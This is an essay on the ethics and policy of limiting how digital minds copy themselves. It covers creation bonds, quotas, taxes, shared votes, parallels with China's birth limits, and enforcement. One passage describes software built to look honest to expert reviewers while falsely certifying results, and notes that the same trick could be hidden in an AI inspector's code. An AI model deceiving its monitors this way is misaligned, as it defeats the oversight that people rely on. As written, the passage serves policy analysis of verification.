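In *Licensing Parents* (1980), LaFollette argued that a state should license an activity if it can seriously harm others, requires some competence to do safely, and has a reasonably reliable test for that competence. Driving and medicine meet these conditions, and he thought raising children does too. He wanted to exclude only people likely to abuse or neglect a child, and did not want to rank everyone else.

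LaFollette's best evidence was adoption. Agencies investigate people who want to adopt and reject some, and few people object, although the applicants may want a child as much as anyone. LaFollette saw no reason to give less protection to children raised by their biological parents. He suggested that people resist the comparison because they still half believe that parents own their children.

Critics doubt that any test could predict who will abuse a child. LaFollette replied that exams for doctors and drivers also make mistakes, and that society accepts those mistakes because the exams prevent serious harm. But wrongly failing people is a bigger problem when the harm is rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 applicants would abuse a child, and a test fails 90% of them and 10% of the others. It would turn away 180 future abusers and 980 people who would not have abused a child. Carrie Buck's case is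 also a reason to worry about who would set the test.

In 2010 LaFollette still defended licensing in principle, but he suggested a milder scheme in which licensed parents would receive tax relief and unlicensed parents would keep their children. A family wrongly refused a licence would then lose only the tax relief. The scheme would also protect fewer children, since the most dangerous parents could choose not to apply.

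### Creation bonds

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. They think societies would soon restrict this, because otherwise even a few people would bankrupt any welfare system by making huge numbers of children they couldn't support. They argue that if such limits would be acceptable for humans with that ability, similar limits may be acceptable for digital minds.

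One of their suggestions is a creation bond, money that a creator must set aside for a new being's needs before making it. The size of the bond depends on the yearly cost of support, the rate of interest and how long the support must last. If support costs $C$ dollars a year and the money earns interest at rate $r$, the creator must set aside $C/r$ to pay for it for ever. To pay for $n$ years, the creator needs

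$$\frac{C}{r}\left(1-\frac{1}{(1+r)^n}\right).$$

At 5% interest, a bond of 20,000 dollars can fund support of 1,000 dollars a year forever, and a bond of about 7,720 dollars can fund it for ten years. Cheaper hardware reduces these sums in proportion. If costs keep falling by a fraction $g$ each year, the bond for permanent support falls to $C/(r+g)$, where $C$ is the first year's cost and $r$ is the interest rate.

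| Yearly cost of support | How long | Bond per copy | Copies that a million dollars can back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dollars | For ever | 20,000 dollars | 50 |
| 1,000 dollars | Ten years | 7,720 dollars | 129 |
| 1,000 dollars, falling 20% a year | For ever | 4,000 dollars | 250 |
| 100 dollars | For ever | 2,000 dollars | 500 |
| 100 dollars | Ten years | 772 dollars | 1,295 |

A bond protects the copy from destitution and the public from having to support it. But it doesn't cap the number of copies, and it restrains copying less as hardware gets cheaper. Regulators would also have to forecast costs. If they set the bond at 4,000 dollars because they expected costs to fall by 20% a year, and costs stayed at 1,000 dollars a year, the money would run out in the fifth year.

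The law would also have to specify how fast the copy must run. Hanson expects an emulation's hardware cost to be roughly proportional to its speed, so a creator could meet a ten-year obligation very cheaply by running the copy at a thousandth of human speed. The copy would then experience less than four days.

A bond would also do little to stop wages falling. A creator who borrows 20,000 dollars at 5% owes 1,000 dollars a year in interest, the same amount the copy would have cost to run without a bond. Copying therefore stays profitable until the copy's earnings fall to about that level. At 7% interest, the level rises to 1,400 dollars, which is still close to subsistence.

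### Quotas on copies

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest allocating reproductive permits by quota. Boulding's scheme could give every girl a certificate because each generation eventually dies, but digital minds need not die. Even if every mind, including each new copy, received a permit for only one copy, the population would keep growing. With two permits each, the number of new copies could double every round. To hold the population steady, regulators would have to fix the total and issue a new permit only when a mind ended.

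A fixed total would protect a basic income fund and limit the size of any bloc of voters. But it would also give owners a reason to end minds, because an owner with no spare permit could start a new mind only by ending an old one. Regulators could avoid this by limiting how many minds people create each year, regardless of how many are ended, but the population would then keep growing slowly.

A tight quota could keep wages up, though the copies might not benefit. Suppose a mind costs 10 dollars a day to run, and the quota makes contract lawyers scarce enough to earn 100. A company that holds the permit and controls the copy can keep the other 90 dollars. Employers would also have a reason to switch to software that nobody counts as a mind, so a quota on digital minds alone might not protect human wages for long.

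A quota system also needs a rule for who gets the permits. An auction would favour the rich. Equal shares for humans would leave digital minds with no say over their own copying. A government could instead allocate permits in proportion to past reproduction. For human births, de la Croix and Gosseries find that dividing permits among countries this way could move more money to poor countries than equal shares would. For digital minds, the same rule would reward whoever had copied most before the quota began, so anyone who expected a quota would hurry to make copies before it started.

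### Tests of a copy's prospects

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that the law should prevent people from creating minds that would not have adequately good lives, whether because of how others would treat them or how they are made. Human parents usually care about their children, but a company or state may not care about minds it creates for profit. Their proposal is the nearest equivalent of LaFollette's licence, although it tests the new mind's prospects as well as the creator's conduct.

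They do not think a mind's approval of its own creation is enough to justify creating it. A designer could build a mind to be glad of a miserable life, so they would avoid creating a mind with such a life even if it approved. They also warn that one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members all consented.

Copies might be easier to assess than parents. If the original has lived well for years in the same kind of work, its record is better evidence about a copy than any exam could be about a future parent. That evidence would be imperfect, because a copy may start without the original's savings, job or spouse. There is also no agreed way to measure a digital mind's welfare, so this kind of licence may fail LaFollette's requirement of a reliable test.

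A welfare test would prevent some misery but would not limit the number of copies. A billion contented copies could still exhaust a basic income fund or win an election. The effect on wages would depend on the test's standard for a good life. If the law held that a good life takes $50 a day, and copies lived on their earnings, creators would have to stop making copies when wages fell to $50 a day. If the law accepted Hanson's view that a hard-working emulation can live well on little more than its hardware costs, wages could fall much further.

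### Taxes on copies

Hanson argues that politicians under pressure to act should tax emulations and copies instead of banning them, and give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than without emulations.

Suppose a government charges each copy 5 dollars a day and divides the money among a million humans who have lost their work. A million copies would bring in 5 dollars a day for each human, and a hundred million would bring in 500. A basic income shared equally among humans and copies would shrink as copies multiply, but this payment would grow. The tax would also raise the lowest wage a copy could accept, because a copy that cost 10 dollars a day to run would need to earn 15.

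The copies themselves would remain poor. Hanson acknowledges in a footnote that, if each copy is counted separately, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. He warns against especially heavy taxes on emulations because he thinks minds who live, trade and borrow on the same terms as everyone else have less reason to revolt. He also concedes that governments often fail to identify and compensate the people who lose from a change. If copies made up a majority of voters, they could repeal even a well-designed tax.

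### Sharing and weighting votes

The law professor Ryan Calo described the problem for elections in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015). In his example, a program announces that it is self-aware, and nobody can disprove this. It has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma* and claims the right to procreate, which for a program means copying itself. Its copies then ask to count towards representation in Congress, and later to vote. Granting all of this would overwhelm the system of government. Calo asks whether the program should lose the right to copy itself or the right to take part in democracy.

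Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a creator could share one vote with all its copies. If a creator made 999 copies, each of the 1,000 minds would hold a thousandth of a vote, so copying would not increase their combined voting power. Without this rule, a creator facing 10,000 other voters could outvote all of them after fourteen doublings, with 16,384 identical minds.

Making copies share a single vote would protect elections, but it would not address wages, welfare budgets or the treatment of copies. It could also become unjust with time, because a copy that has lived apart from its original for twenty years may disagree with it about everything. If a thousand copies shared the vote, that copy would still hold only a thousandth of it. The rule would also have to be extended to newly designed minds, which have no original whose vote they could share. Otherwise, a political party could order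 a million minds designed to support it. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They would also allow the law to limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if these had the same moral status as other minds, so that nobody would gain from making them.

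How much copies lose by sharing one vote depends on what voting is for. In the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo contrasts two views. If elections exist to gather different perspectives and find the truth, a thousand minds that reason identically add little to what one of them could contribute. But if elections exist to add up preferences, giving those minds a single vote badly undercounts them, even though they reason alike.

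In *The Age of Em*, Hanson judges that one vote per emulation would work badly, but that weighting votes by speed seems feasible. A mind that ran a thousand times as fast as a human brain might then have a thousand votes. Hardware costs rise roughly in line with speed, so the same hardware could run either that one mind or a thousand minds at human speed, with a thousand votes either way. Splitting the hardware among more copies would therefore add no votes, but buying more hardware would, so political power would follow wealth. Officials would also need intrusive monitoring to know how fast each mind was running. Biological humans would have little influence, because Hanson expects the typical emulation to run about a thousand times as fast as they do.

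## Do the human precedents carry over to copied minds?

Shulman and Bostrom defend limits on copying by imagining a reactor that turns garden debris into babies, rather than by citing China or any other country that restricted births. Ryan Calo comes closer to using a historical precedent, because his hypothetical self-copying program cites a court case about compulsory sterilisation. The literature on digital minds seems to contain no direct comparison between the one-child policy and limits on copying.

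### The garden-debris argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If people could make a baby every few minutes from garden debris, societies would restrict how fast they did it.
2. Those restrictions would be morally acceptable.
3. Similar digital minds have equal moral status under the non-discrimination principles, so a rule that is acceptable for humans in some situation is acceptable for them in the same situation.
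4. Digital minds could copy themselves about as fast as people with reactors could make babies.
5. Therefore, similar limits on digital minds would be acceptable.

Shulman and Bostrom treat the first premise as likely and the second as a condition that the conclusion depends on.

A society's willingness to restrict births does not show that it is entitled to. Eight Supreme Court justices upheld compulsory sterilisation, and Chinese officials forced women to have abortions to meet targets that their leaders considered essential. Restricting reactors needs a better justification, and the threat to the welfare system provides one. Someone using a reactor to make a baby every ten minutes would make 52,560 a year, and about 150 such people would match all of China's births in 2025. Song Jian also argued that limits were necessary, but he relied on a faulty projection, whereas the danger from reactors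 would be obvious within weeks.

The argument is weaker for copies than for reactor babies, because a baby needs years of support, while a copy of a contract lawyer can earn a lawyer's wage almost immediately. Copies strain a welfare system only if they cannot earn enough to cover their running costs, or if the state pays everyone an income whether they work or not. The argument therefore supports requiring creators to provide for their copies more than it supports capping the number of self-supporting copies.

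It also supports slowing reproduction better than it supports a ban. People who lost their reactors could still have children in the ordinary way. An emulation might have no other way to reproduce, since Hanson doubts that early emulation technology could create a baby's brain from scratch. A complete ban on copying would then take away all its reproductive liberty.

The non-discrimination principles do not require identical rules for everyone. Bostrom and Shulman note that two beings can have the same moral status and still deserve to be treated differently, as when a younger patient would gain more from life-saving care than an older one. They think the ease of copying may call for separate rules on reproduction. One test for prejudice is whether the law would also apply such a rule to a human with a reactor. A limit of one new mind a year for everybody would pass, even if it mostly restricted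 digital minds in practice, but a law that let humans use reactors freely and forbade emulations to copy themselves would fail.

Bostrom and Shulman also accept that the principles may need narrowing to fit a politically feasible settlement. Political feasibility is a weaker reason for unequal rules, because people have defended many unjust laws on the same grounds.

### Favouring humans or limiting copies

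Shulman and Bostrom think society must favour humans, restrict copying or do some of both. There is a precedent for favouring humans in the way states give more welfare to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners who would benefit more, and many people believe that communities may put their own members first. But Shulman and Bostrom note that this principle would also protect digital minds who work in a community as administrators or assistants, perhaps ahead of human strangers on the other side of the world. They add that people have used similar claims to privilege to excuse the oppression of many human groups, and ask whether privileging humans over digital minds would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy.

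A limit on copying can take effect before there is anyone to mistreat. The philosopher Jan Narveson's view is that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On that view, an emulation that was never created has no complaint, unlike an existing one that the state leaves without the power to run. If good new lives are valuable in themselves, as others believe, a strict limit could waste most of the future's potential value. On either view, the existing minds who wanted copies lose something.

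A limit on copying does not determine how to treat digital minds that already exist. In that case, Shulman and Bostrom find a compromise attractive in which humans keep 0.01% of all resources and digital minds get the rest. If digital minds made the economy a million times larger, the human share would still be a hundred times everything humanity has today. Favouring humans would therefore take only a small share of total resources, but humans would depend on a much larger population continuing to honour the bargain.

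### How copying differs from childbirth

China's birth limits were cruel largely because officials could prevent a birth only by acting on a woman's body. A government could limit the copying of digital minds without operating on anyone, by capping chip production or requiring a permit to start a mind on an empty machine. This advantage shrinks once a mind is running, because the computer is then the nearest thing the mind has to a body, and someone with full access to the machine might be able to read the mind's thoughts.

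A cap on hardware would more reliably limit the total work digital minds can do than the number of minds. If hardware costs rise in proportion to speed, as Hanson expects, the hardware for a million minds at human speed could run a billion minds at a thousandth of that speed. The cap could still support wages, which depend on how much work copies do, but it would not protect a basic income fund or an election that counts each mind equally.

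#### Who makes the copy

China mostly punished the people who wanted the child, whereas the party that wants to copy a digital mind may be a company. A limit on duplicating workers for profit restricts commercial freedom, which governments routinely do, and the worker may not want to be copied. Bostrom and Shulman list involuntary copying with imprisonment and murder among the abuses that could happen unseen inside a computer. A law that let each mind veto its own copying would therefore extend reproductive liberty.

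Letting minds veto their own copying would not hold numbers down for long, because employers would choose minds who agreed to be copied. Companies could also design workers who wanted copies of themselves. Limiting a company's copying would then also limit its workers' reproduction, and regulators would have to decide how much weight to give a wish that the company had built in for profit.

#### Unauthorised copies

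An illegal copy of an adult mind starts with an adult's memories and plans. If how a mind came to exist does not affect its moral status, the copy has the same claim to continue as one made with a permit. Deleting it after one second would destroy one second of experience that its original does not share, which many of the emulations Hanson describes would hardly mind. Deleting it after a year could amount to killing a person, because it would have lived separately from its original for that long. Chinese law let officials fine the parents of an over-quota child but did not let them kill the child.

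A government could leave the copy running and punish whoever made it, but the penalty would have to be severe. If an illegal copy earns its owner 90 dollars a day above its running costs for a year, and inspectors catch one owner in ten, the fine would have to exceed about 330,000 dollars per copy to make the crime unprofitable on average.

A court could also pause an illegal copy and store it until a permit became available. It could use the method Bostrom and Shulman recommend for the most advanced AI systems, which is to permanently store enough information to revive them later. They suggest that developers spend about 0.1% of the cost of running a system on this. But an indefinite pause may be little better for the copy than deletion. If owners usually got permits eventually, they would also have a reason to copy first and apply later.

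Illegal copies would need a safe way to ask for help. China's unregistered children suffered for something their parents had done, and a hidden copy could suffer much more. Hanson imagines pirates stealing one copy of an emulation and torturing millions of duplicates into working as slaves. A copy that escaped would have little reason to go to the police if doing so risked deletion. A better law would have officials register every copy they found and penalize only its maker.

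#### Correcting a mistake

China's birth limits have been hard to undo. Patricia Thornton writes in *Why Xi's Pro-Natalist Turn is Failing* that few reversals of reproductive policy have failed so visibly. Permits and fines had helped officials prevent births but could not make people want children.

A copying limit that left too few digital minds would be much easier to correct than a birth limit that left too few people. The government could lift it, and copying every mind once would double the population. The copies would already be trained adults. If the limit were too loose, though, nobody could remove the extra minds without killing or suspending them. This is a reason to begin with a strict limit on copying and relax it later.

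Governments would need to relax any limit on copying gradually. Hanson argues that computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians delayed emulation, so the eventual change would be more sudden and the first minds to be copied would have a bigger advantage over latecomers. Governments may also keep a limit after the reason for it has gone, as China did with its birth limits when fertility was already low.

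#### Rules made by a minority

Chinese officials who enforced the one-child rule generally had to obey it, but human legislators who limited copying would be restricting something they could not do themselves. American sterilisation laws are a closer precedent in this respect, because legislators wrote them for people in institutions and prisons.

The garden-debris case leaves out this problem because everyone in it has a reactor. Suppose instead that only one ethnic group has reactors, and everyone else votes to limit their use. A limit that kept the welfare system solvent might still be fair if the majority would accept it for themselves, but one designed to stop the group from ever winning an election would be much harder to defend. A limit on copying could do both, and it might be hard to tell which purpose legislators passed it for.

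If digital minds came to outnumber humans anyway, human control of copying would be minority rule. Shulman and Bostrom think it can be right to protect a minority that is expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos or the British royal family. They think the case would be stronger if the digital majority agreed to the arrangement, and they discuss creating minds that would reliably agree. But they recognise that many people would object to parents who used genetic engineering to give their children particular loyalties.

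### Could anyone enforce a limit?

China could enforce its birth limits without help from other countries because a nine-month pregnancy is hard to hide from neighbours and few couples could go abroad to have a child. A digital mind, however, can cross a border as a file. Hanson argued in 1994 that without a world government or strong agreements between countries, a ban would only delay emulations until some country developed them. Even with a world government, people might copy minds secretly and hide them with encryption. Global coordination would therefore also require surveillance, which he considers hard to manage.

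How much surveillance a limit needs depends on its purpose. Enough copies to push down wages would use a lot of electricity and produce a lot of heat. Hanson expects cooling pipes to fill about half the volume of an emulation city, so inspectors might detect a large illegal population without looking inside any computer. But a few mistreated copies could fit on machines that attracted no attention. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society must be able to monitor privately owned computers to protect such copies, and suggest an equivalent of child protection services.

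They also suggest a way to do this without exposing private information. A digital mind with full access to the computer would inspect it, report whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Anyone could examine the inspector's source code to verify how it worked. Hanson describes police copies that similarly study private information and report only violations of the law.

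Publishing an inspector's code may not be enough to show that the inspector is honest. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest whose entrants wrote deceptive software for an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty. The software had to look honest to experts who read its code, yet confirm fake warheads as real ones. The winning program did this by changing how many bytes of data it analysed. Assadi uses the contest to question "treaty bots", robots that rival powers would build together to enforce their agreements, but the same trick could be hidden in an inspector's code.

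Enforcement also has to cover every country that could gain from copying. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues that only a "singleton" could control evolution among emulations and other advanced minds in the long run. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, such as a world government or a stable alliance of leading powers. If one country gave up some productivity to protect a way of life it valued, rivals that didn't would outgrow it. The country would eventually have to abandon its policy or lose its influence. With fast copying this could happen quickly, and countries that saw it coming might abandon their policies even sooner.

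Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to prohibition for most purposes, and would reserve outright bans for the most dangerous kinds of mind. He also warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. That is a much greater danger than a bad birth policy in one country, whose citizens may be able to vote the government out, as Indians did in 1977.

Assadi thinks a single world power is only one of three ways to prevent competition from deciding the future. Countries could also coordinate closely without a common government, or defence could become so much easier than attack that each country could ignore its rivals. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, managed a shared fishery in the 1970s by limiting licences, drawing lots for fishing spots and watching one another. Countries have also cooperated globally to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But copied minds hidden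 in computers would be harder for rivals to watch than fishing boats.

Assadi also notes that very different countries have adopted similar rules on human cloning. These rules may be the closest existing precedent for an international limit on copying people, but human cloning is easier to limit than the copying of digital workers, because a cloned baby takes as long to raise as any other child and offers its maker little profit.

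Assadi gives readers a way to turn their own estimates into a minimum chance of failure, but does not estimate how likely coordination is. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that no world government will form, a 70% chance that strong coordination will also be missing if none forms, and a 75% chance that defence will not be strong enough if both are missing. That reader must accept at least a 42% chance (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75) that competition will determine the future, unless something like extinction happens first. To be confident that humanity can choose its future, one must be confident that there will be a world government, strong coordination or strong enough defence.

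### Proposals in 2026

Between February and April 2026, researchers interviewed 29 experts about governing digital minds, including nine philosophers and five legal scholars. The group was weighted towards people involved in AI safety in the United States and Britain. Almost all opposed legislation for now. They were uncertain which AI systems might be conscious and which policies would help, and they feared locking in rules that would be hard to reverse. All 25 who discussed international coordination between experts supported it.

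The interviews produced no published proposal for permits, quotas or other limits on copying. The interviewers listed open questions for the field, including whether to restrict the creation of digital minds and how many there should be. Bostrom and Shulman were similarly cautious, writing in 2023 that it was too early to call for government regulation. They also preferred countries to act together, so that those most concerned about ethics would not fall behind.

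The recent paper *Three kinds of digital minds governance* considers the creation of digital minds more broadly, and distinguishes policies by whether they aim at prevention, protection or integration. A limit on copying could both prevent some minds from existing and protect those that do.

*Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* discusses conditions for ending preventive rules, including abundant computing power, reliable ways to monitor digital minds' welfare, and enough expert agreement about which systems are digital minds and whether their lives would be good. These conditions would tie the end of a limit to evidence instead of a date, but a government that wanted to keep the limit could always demand more evidence.

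Regulators would need some of that evidence before they could enforce a limit. *Some preconditions for effective digital minds governance* warns of gross errors about which systems are digital minds and what their interests are. Regulators who mistook ordinary software for minds would restrict the copying of harmless programs, while owners could make unlimited copies of any real minds that regulators failed to recognise.
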